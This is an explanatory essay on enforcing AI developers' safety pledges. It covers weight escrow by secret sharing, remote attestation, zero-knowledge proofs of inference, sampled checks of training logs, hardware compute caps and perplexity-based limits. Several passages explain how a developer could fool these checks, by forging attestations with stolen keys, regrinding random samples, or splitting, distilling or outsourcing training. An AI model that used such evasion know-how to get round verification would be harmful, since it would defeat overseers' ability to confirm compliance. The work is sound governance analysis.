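Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, makes it possible to divide a key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it, while any two learn nothing. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. Choose a formula at random that equals 7 when x is 0, such as 7 + 2x + 3x². Give the five holders its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating (3 × 12) − (3 × 23) + 40 = 7. Two holders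 can't, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through their two points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic, so that two shares do not even narrow down the possibilities.)

If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share, and the losses are independent, the chance that three or more lose theirs is about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one holder kept the whole key. The same calculation applies to theft, but it doesn't hold if the risks are linked, for instance if one court can give orders to three of the holders.

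Someone must also check that the encrypted file contains the model. An inspector can best do this before the model is retired, by running the deposited weights and comparing their outputs with those of the public version. Anthropic could then publish a hash commitment to the encrypted file, so that each archive could later confirm that its copy was unchanged.

Such a deposit would stop Anthropic from breaking this part of the pledge, because it could no longer destroy the model by itself. It would still have to deposit each new model. A smart contract could hold a bond that Anthropic would lose if it missed a deposit, since the contract would need only a list of models, a date and the inspector's signature. The list would have to come from someone outside the company, because Anthropic could otherwise leave a model off it.

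### The Clipper chip

Key escrow has a bad reputation among cryptographers, largely because of the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the government listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department. One half was useless alone, but investigators with legal authority could obtain both and decrypt the calls.

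The scheme was easy to avoid. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to decrypt the call, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that about one in 65,536 random blocks would pass this check. A computer could find one in about 40 minutes on average, and the caller could then use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. People could also use other encryption software. Few customers bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

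Critics also objected that the scheme would create a security risk even if it worked. The two agencies' files could together unlock every Clipper phone, so a spy who copied both could listen to calls that nobody could have decrypted without the escrow. Splitting the keys offered little protection against government abuse, since both agencies were part of the executive branch.

Escrow would expose model weights to similar risks. A thief who now has to break into Anthropic could instead corrupt three key holders and take a copy from the least secure archive. Any three holders could also release the model against the company's wishes, or prevent its recovery by refusing to cooperate. Choosing holders in different countries would make it harder for one government to control them, but more governments would then have a holder they could pressure.

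Thieves would gain little from an old model that is less capable than freely downloadable ones, but Anthropic's pledge also covers models it uses heavily internally, some of which may be more capable than any on the market. Anthropic could make a theft less harmful by waiting a few years to deposit these models' weights, but until then outsiders would have to trust that the company was keeping them.

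## Proving what a computer has run

A bond can be forfeited for a breach, or a key holder can respond to one, only if someone can establish what the developer's computers did. The developer's own records are weak evidence because the developer can write whatever it likes in them. Hash commitments, remote attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and random recomputation make such records harder to fake, but the resources they require differ greatly.

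### Hash commitments and public logs

A hash commitment uses a hash function to compute a fingerprint of a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same fingerprint.

A rival could work out the contents of a predictable file from its hash. If the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the rival could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

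For a large collection, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing the files, then hashing the fingerprints in pairs, and repeating until only one fingerprint is left. To show that one file among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) belongs to the collection, the developer reveals that file and 20 fingerprints totaling 640 bytes. An inspector can therefore examine one step of a training run without seeing the others.

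The developer also needs to publish the fingerprints somewhere it can't edit them later. A public log works if each new entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it, so that any change to an old entry alters all the later ones. Web browsers use such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A dishonest operator could still show one version to regulators and another to journalists, so independent witnesses have to compare copies.

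Hashing a finished file takes almost no computation, but a hash commitment proves only that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. A developer could commit to an invented training log, or to an accurate log of one run while hiding another.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation ties a record to a physical chip. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a developer's server is running an agreed monitoring program:

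1. At the factory, the chipmaker gives the chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then recognise the chip's signatures, but only the chip can make them.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the monitoring program. The hashes go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite, so a malicious program can't erase the evidence that it was loaded.
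3. The regulator sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs this number together with the stored hashes and a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected environment. (Many chips sign with a second key that the factory key certifies.)
5. The regulator checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the chipmaker and makes sure that the chipmaker hasn't revoked any of them. The random number rules out a replay of an old statement.
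6. The regulator compares the hashes with those of the agreed program. If they match, it can use the new public key to send data that only this program can read.

The last step assumes that the regulator knows what the program does. Somebody has to review the source code and confirm that it compiles into exactly the file with that hash. A program with a security hole can still pass attestation, and an attacker could exploit the hole after the chip has signed its statement. The attested program can also sign its own results. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues use this in *Attestable Audits* to run safety benchmarks that neither the developer nor the auditor can tamper with.

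Attestation adds fairly little overhead on recent AI chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid measured a 1–3% loss in throughput when language models ran in protected mode on Nvidia's B200 chips. With standard software settings the loss was 30–40%, which they attribute to avoidable configuration choices. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests on a single H100, an older chip, took about 21% longer with a 7-billion-weight model and 27–30% longer with a 30-billion-weight one.

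The load on the chip explains part of this variation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an H100 test in which throughput fell by 15.4% with one request at a time but only 2.9% with 64 at once. Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay for each operation the host computer sends to the chip, and a larger batch spreads that delay over more requests. A busy, well-configured data centre might therefore lose only a few percent of its throughput.

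The outsider has to trust the chipmaker, which holds the root keys and writes the firmware. Song adds that Nvidia-style attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, would naturally hold their root keys too, so outsiders would be relying on the company's own signature to check its claims.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

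Since 2024, Apple has used attestation and a public log to back a privacy pledge. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple promises that these servers will use the data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that Apple's staff will have no way to see it.

Apple records the hash of every software version for these servers in a public log. Before sending a request, an iPhone checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is in the log. An outside company relays the traffic to hide the user's internet address, which makes it harder to steer one person's data to a compromised machine. Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, supplies tools for testing it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for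 reports of the most serious flaws.

The scheme works because each phone checks the server before sending it any data. If an Apple engineer quietly installed server software that saved people's requests, phones would not send data to that server. To get around this check, Apple would have to list that version of the software where researchers could find it, or change the software on the phones.

Apple could do either alone, since it designs the chips, certifies their keys, runs the log and writes the phone software. The pledge is therefore not technically self-enforcing, though many breaches would leave public evidence. Researchers would still have to spot the breach, and Apple has released source code for only some components, so they must study the rest in compiled form.

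Outsiders usually have no device that could block an AI developer from breaking a safety pledge. For example, a company that already has its chips and data needs nothing more from outsiders to start a training run.

### When the chip's owner is the suspect

Commercial hardware protections usually aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated commercial server processors. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements that pass as genuine. The team needed physical access but no expensive equipment. The chipmakers replied that they don't promise their products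 will resist physical attacks.

That limit is reasonable for a hospital that rents cloud servers, because the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own machines. Under a safety pledge, the developer has a reason to cheat, and it may also own the chips and control the building. With a single stolen key, it might be able to sign statements for an imaginary server running approved software while its real servers ran something else. The chipmaker can revoke the key only after someone discovers the theft.

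Stronger hardware could help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, wants a public programme to develop the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues describe, in an enclosure that would respond to tampering by erasing the chip's secrets and disabling it. IFP estimates that the research would take about three years and cost about $30 million, after which industry would have to finish the design and adopt it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. Until then, inspectors would have to back up attestation with seals, cameras and visits.

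A chip can also become less secure over time, even if nobody opens it. The factory fixes the chip's identity key, and often the code that checks the first signature at startup, and the chip may stay in service for years. Most attestation today uses elliptic-curve signatures, which an attacker with a large quantum computer could break by calculating the secret key from the public one. No software update can change a key or code fixed in silicon.

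Official assessments from late 2026 suggest that designers should plan for this now but needn't be alarmed. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, the family of problems on which the main replacements for elliptic curves are based. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption and signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

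The same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

A cautious designer could build a hash-based signature scheme into the chip, because its security depends only on the hash function, though its signatures are larger. Regulators could also enter each attestation in a public log on the day they receive it. Someone who broke the key years later could then forge new attestations but couldn't insert them among the earlier entries.

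### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, then attaches a proof to each output. The proof shows that a model with those weights produced the output from a given input, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Much of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which can be checked with a method from the 1970s. If a developer claims that matrices A and B multiply to give C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and check whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the full product by the ordinary method takes about 10¹² multiplications, while the check takes only 3 × 10⁸. If C contains an error and each number in r is picked at random from two billion possibilities,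 the check will miss the error with a probability of at most one in two billion. Many proof systems combine related random tests with cryptographic commitments, so that the verifier doesn't have to handle the matrices at all.

The prover's work is much heavier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips do rough 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs require exact arithmetic, often on much larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and had to work through the model layer by layer.

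The overhead of proving a computation has nevertheless fallen quickly. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues, Song, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. They aren't strictly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ.

| System | Date | Model size (weights) | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
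| VeriLoRA | 2026 | 3–13 billion | One step of light fine-tuning | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Sable | November 2026 | 32 billion | A 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds; 41–50 times the normal computation across Sable's tests |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | 400.7 billion, with 16.15 billion active per token | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token window | 71–93 times the normal time to process the input |

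Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system currently suits open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70–95 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

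Both systems prove statements about an integer copy of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies between machines. Solberg found that the copy of the 32-billion-weight model and the original agreed on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A proof about the copy therefore doesn't establish what the original would have written, so a developer would have to serve the copy to its customers.

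Song's system checks the original arithmetic, within a tolerance, but proves only random parts of each response. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, proving still took about 103 times as long as running the model. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, which would roughly double the total computation.

A valid proof also doesn't show that a large model ran. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller computation. This cheats a customer who paid for the large model. A regulator would probably worry more about a powerful model that the developer never committed to, and proofs about the declared model would not reveal it.

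Proving a whole training run this way is not yet feasible. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of 5,000 to 11,000 times for proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model. If the lower figure held for a $100 million training run, the proof would cost $500 billion. Before the 2026 results came out, IFP called cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, and that is still true of training.

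A proof takes less computation if it covers only the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves a committed model performs as well as its developer says on text an auditor chooses. For 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Because the proof doesn't cover training, the proving time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, but the proof also can't show how much compute the training used.

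### Checking random samples

An inspector can leave most of a training run unchecked if the developer can't predict which parts the inspector will check. The developer commits to a log of every step, the inspector picks some steps at random, and someone repeats those steps and compares the results with the log.

If 1% of the logged steps are false, one random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss is

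0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so the inspector catches at least one false step with a probability of about 95%. Raising this to 99% takes 459 checks. The length of the log hardly matters, and 300 checks work as well for ten million steps as for a hundred thousand.

To have a 95% chance of finding a false step, the inspector needs roughly 3 divided by the proportion of steps that are false. That is 3,000 checks if one step in a thousand is false and 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. If a developer falsified a single step in a million, 300 checks would find it only 0.03% of the time. Sampling is therefore poor at finding a small, deliberate change, but it suits pledges that a developer could break only by falsifying much of the log, such as a promise to use an approved dataset throughout training.

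In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and commits to the data at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them without showing the customer the weights.

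Logging made training 11–28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights and 18–36% slower for one with 8 billion, depending on block size. With the largest blocks, checking one block of the bigger model took about two minutes, so 300 checks would take about ten hours on one machine, plus preparation. Storage could be a greater burden, since the same settings used 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, or about 87 terabytes for a million.

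Jin and colleagues recognise that a careful cheat would tamper with as few blocks as possible. They suggest that customers focus their checks on the blocks where tampering is most likely. For example, a customer who fears that someone has altered the training data could check the block that reads it.

The developer must commit to its log before anyone chooses the sample, and it must not control the choice. If it derived the sample from a hash of the log, it could make trivial changes to the log, each producing a new sample, until one contained no falsified steps. With a 4.9% chance of escaping detection each time, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

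An inspector can prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the developer has committed. Otherwise the sample has to be large enough to defeat repeated attempts. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims to keep the total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, so the chance per attempt must be below 2⁻¹⁰⁴. If half the work is false, each check halves the chance that it goes undetected, so this takes 105 checks. Song uses that many in each of three groups.

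Rerunning an honest developer's computation can also give slightly different numbers, because chips may add long sums in a different order. The inspector must either accept small differences or require the developer to use software that always gives identical results. Jin and colleagues found that checking a model's answers in one common 16-bit format required accepting differences large enough for an attacker to exploit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that ensuring identical results would add 1.6–8.2% to the cost of training.

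Whoever repeats the work also needs access to the weights. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method for checking a model's answers, records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Another provider can verify these with a fraction of the original computation, but it needs a copy of the model. An outside inspector could steal the weights, and running the check inside a trusted execution environment brings back the problem of physical access.

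Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer answer each random challenge with a zero-knowledge proof instead. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate for proving training by existing methods was about 500,000 times the cost of training, but comparing the two makes the new design look cheaper than it is, because the 2–10% leaves out the cost of generating the proofs. The design also has 13 open problems, and a working prototype is about three years away. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), although many leading models depend on at least one of these.

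The design addresses invented logs by having an inspector attach a recording device to the network cables between the servers. The developer would then have to show that its logged computations produced the traffic on those cables. But the device records only the cables it is attached to, so the inspector would have nothing to sample from a run on undeclared chips elsewhere.

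## Limits on scaling

A pledge to stop or slow down can depend on how much compute a developer uses, how capable its models become, or how fast they improve. Compute caps are the best candidates for technical enforcement, because a chip can count operations more easily than anyone can measure capability or progress. But a fixed cap limits capability less each year, because the same amount of compute can train a more capable model.

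### Counting to 10²⁶

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Regulators rely on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

Suppose a developer pledges never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It has 100,000 chips, each of which performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (about 40% of the top 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100). Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so they reach the cap after

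10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. By then each chip has performed 10²¹ operations, and the developer has used about 69 million chip-hours.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could enforce a rough version of this cap today. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, in records the developer can't edit, and they can suspend a customer's account. But the developer could rent more chips from a second company or buy its own. A cloud company that enforced the cap would also turn away one of its largest customers.

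### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to find out whether a developer used its own chips for a prohibited training run in the past few months. The method relies on the fact that a chip must hold some of a model's weights in its memory to train it.

1. From time to time, each chip's firmware logs a snapshot of the weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. Hardware features attest that the chip is running this firmware.
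2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs. For each snapshot, the developer has to produce a matching transcript. Both sides can work with hashes, so the inspector doesn't see the model.
4. The two sides check that training according to the transcript would have produced the snapshot. Shavit suggests doing this on a neutral cluster of computers that both trust.
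5. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that the developer can't hide some of them from the inspector.

The inspector can then work out from the transcripts how much compute each model took, and needs to check only a small sample of chips. If a prohibited run used 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. The inspector would detect the run only if such a chip had also saved a snapshot during it.

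The same records could support other rules. An inspector could check what share of the training steps used a particular method, or whether the data included code for breaking into computers. Shavit also suggests combined rules, such as a limit on test scores only for models with more than a certain amount of one kind of training.

The check in step 4 needs a secure and efficient protocol, which Shavit leaves to future research. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, so a developer could do smaller training runs on those chips without leaving logs.

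Shavit also assumes a developer that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The 29-day run in the example could start and finish between two quarterly inspections, and the developer could copy the finished weights elsewhere before anyone read the logs. Inspectors could therefore prove a breach afterwards, but preventing one would require the chips themselves to stop running.

### Meters, licences and the guarantee processor

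The cheapest way to make chips stop at a licensed limit would use counters they already have. Nvidia's H100 tracks its operations, memory accesses and power use, and a licence could set a maximum for any of these. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

Petrie, the lead researcher on the guarantee processor, has also designed a meter that would sit inside the AI chip. It consists of thousands of small security blocks, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls with each computation. To get more, the block generates a fresh random number (to prevent replays, as in remote attestation), and whoever controls the licences signs it. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in the silicon. When the allowance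 reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip starts producing errors.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one by one, but they would be spread over the chip's surface with no enclosure around them.

The developer in the example could receive an allowance of 10²¹ operations per chip. This limits how much computation each chip does rather than how much goes into a training run. A chip that answers customers' questions for a month also uses up its allowance, so the developer would need regular refills to stay in business, and it could use those refills for one very long training run.

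A guarantee processor could do better because it can read the data entering and leaving the chip. It could keep a running total for each model, and the design allows chips to combine their totals without counting any operation twice. However, security would depend entirely on this processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor. The rule would also have to define an operation precisely. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a cap that treated the two alike would restrict some developers more than others.

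Under a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal performance rather than stop working completely. At that speed, the 29-day run would take almost eight years. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence, so the commercial side of the idea isn't new.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

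| Mechanism | What it would do for a compute cap | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and account suspension | Count a customer's chip-hours and cut it off | Deployable now |
| Training transcripts, as in Shavit's scheme | Prove afterwards how much compute a model took | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering, including by a guarantee processor | Count operations and stop at a limit | Requires R&D |
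| Expiring licences | Slow or stop a chip that lacks fresh approval | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to resist a determined owner |
| Joint approval of training runs | Start a large run only if several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the work began in January 2027, a cap of this kind would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Developers that want to bind themselves before then can rely only on the cloud company and the inspector.

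Someone other than the developer would also have to sign the licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. Many states would object, because whoever can withhold licences can shut down another country's AI. A single company's pledge raises a smaller version of the same problem, since a regulator or foundation that stopped responding to the company could halt its ordinary work.

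### How a fixed cap weakens

A cap enforced by guarantee processors would meet four of the five conditions, but the developer could still get around it, even without a hidden data centre.

A developer could evade the cap by splitting the training into smaller runs. It might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save the weights, and continue later in what it calls a new run. Two such runs total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the cap. The guarantee processor could prevent this by attaching the running total to the weights, provided that it encrypts the weights so nobody can load them without the total.

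Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is harder to deal with. It transfers much of the older model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The new model's compute total starts at zero because it shares no weights with the old one. The rule could add the older model's compute to the total, but the outputs are ordinary text, and a guarantee processor can't identify who or what wrote it. The older model might also belong to another company.

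Reinforcement learning creates a similar difficulty. In this stage, which follows pretraining (learning to predict text), the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The attempts consist mostly of generating text, which chips also do when serving customers. A cap that covers only updates to the weights lets the developer use any amount of computation on attempts. If the cap also covers attempts, the developer can outsource them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that an outside company could run the attempts, grade them and send back the results.

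These later stages matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early that the basis for laws tied to the scale of pretraining was weakening. Caputo also thought pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but that view has held up less well because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again in 2026.

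Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if the developer followed it in good faith. In an older forecast, CNAS projected that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't affect a cap on operations. If algorithms alone improved threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would after three years allow a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. To keep the permitted level of ability the same, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

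A chip could lower its own cap on a schedule, but the schedule's author would have to guess the rate of improvement years ahead. It might be safer for the chip to accept any lower cap that an outside body signs, and never a higher one. The developer would then face a large risk if that body judged badly.

### Perplexity as a limit on ability

A limit on ability would apply however the developer had reached it, but it needs a number that everyone can agree on. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models, and base shared safety standards, on how well the models predict text. For a text of N tokens,

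perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. The quantity inside the brackets, minus sign included, is the loss, so the loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

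OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (roughly 2.1). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

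Loss would suit an automatic limit in some ways, because measuring it takes one pass through a fixed text and no human has to judge the answers. It can also be measured during pretraining, so a guarantee processor could in principle test the model every few hours and halt the run when the loss reached 0.76. But people would have to decide whether the company's monitoring was good enough to lift the limit.

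Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that each company tests on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the loss per token of their models can't be compared directly. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −250. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 1.0 per token. If the second's divides it into 200 longer tokens, its loss is 1.25, and it appears weaker. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this. Companies would also have to use the same text, and an outsider would have to keep it secret so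 that no company could train its model to do badly on it.

Secrecy wouldn't prevent every trick. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z (because p = 0 for that token), yet it could be as capable as any other model. That trick would be easy to spot, but Ivanov suspects there are subtler ones.

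Kaplan's other main objection is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between those models. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

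Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with public weights from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, the models still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore cut the rate of progress to about 52% of its usual level (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this estimate applies to the leading closed models. If it does, the limit would slow developers considerably, but it would not stop them at any particular level of ability.

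Outsiders currently couldn't verify such a limit. The Rupture Brief reports that neither Pachocki's essay nor the one Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators inside the companies. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. Without evaluators like those Kaplan proposes, outsiders have to trust the company that such a pause happened.

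Developers could instead measure finished models, which would capture the effects of reinforcement learning. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are "getting harder to measure". In early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on its tests for these abilities that the conclusion in its Risk Report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, an independent evaluator. METR thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

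### Why no meter could have called Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research depends on pace. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. It also reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private version's indicators.

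In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

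Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, expectations count as well as observations.

A meter can't measure an expectation, and it would also have struggled to measure the observed rate. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees, and settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that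 much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

The choice of when the earlier period starts can decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. Suppose an index of ability is rising by 26 points a year. If it rose by 13 points a year in the earlier period, the rate has doubled and the company has crossed the threshold. If an analyst starts that period a few months later and gets 14 points a year, the ratio is 1.86 and the company hasn't crossed it. A program could apply either definition of the earlier period perfectly, but someone would have to pick one beforehand without knowing which would turn out to be sensible.

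Applying the policy also requires determining why progress sped up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. That figure depends on how fast progress would have been without the help, which no instrument can measure.

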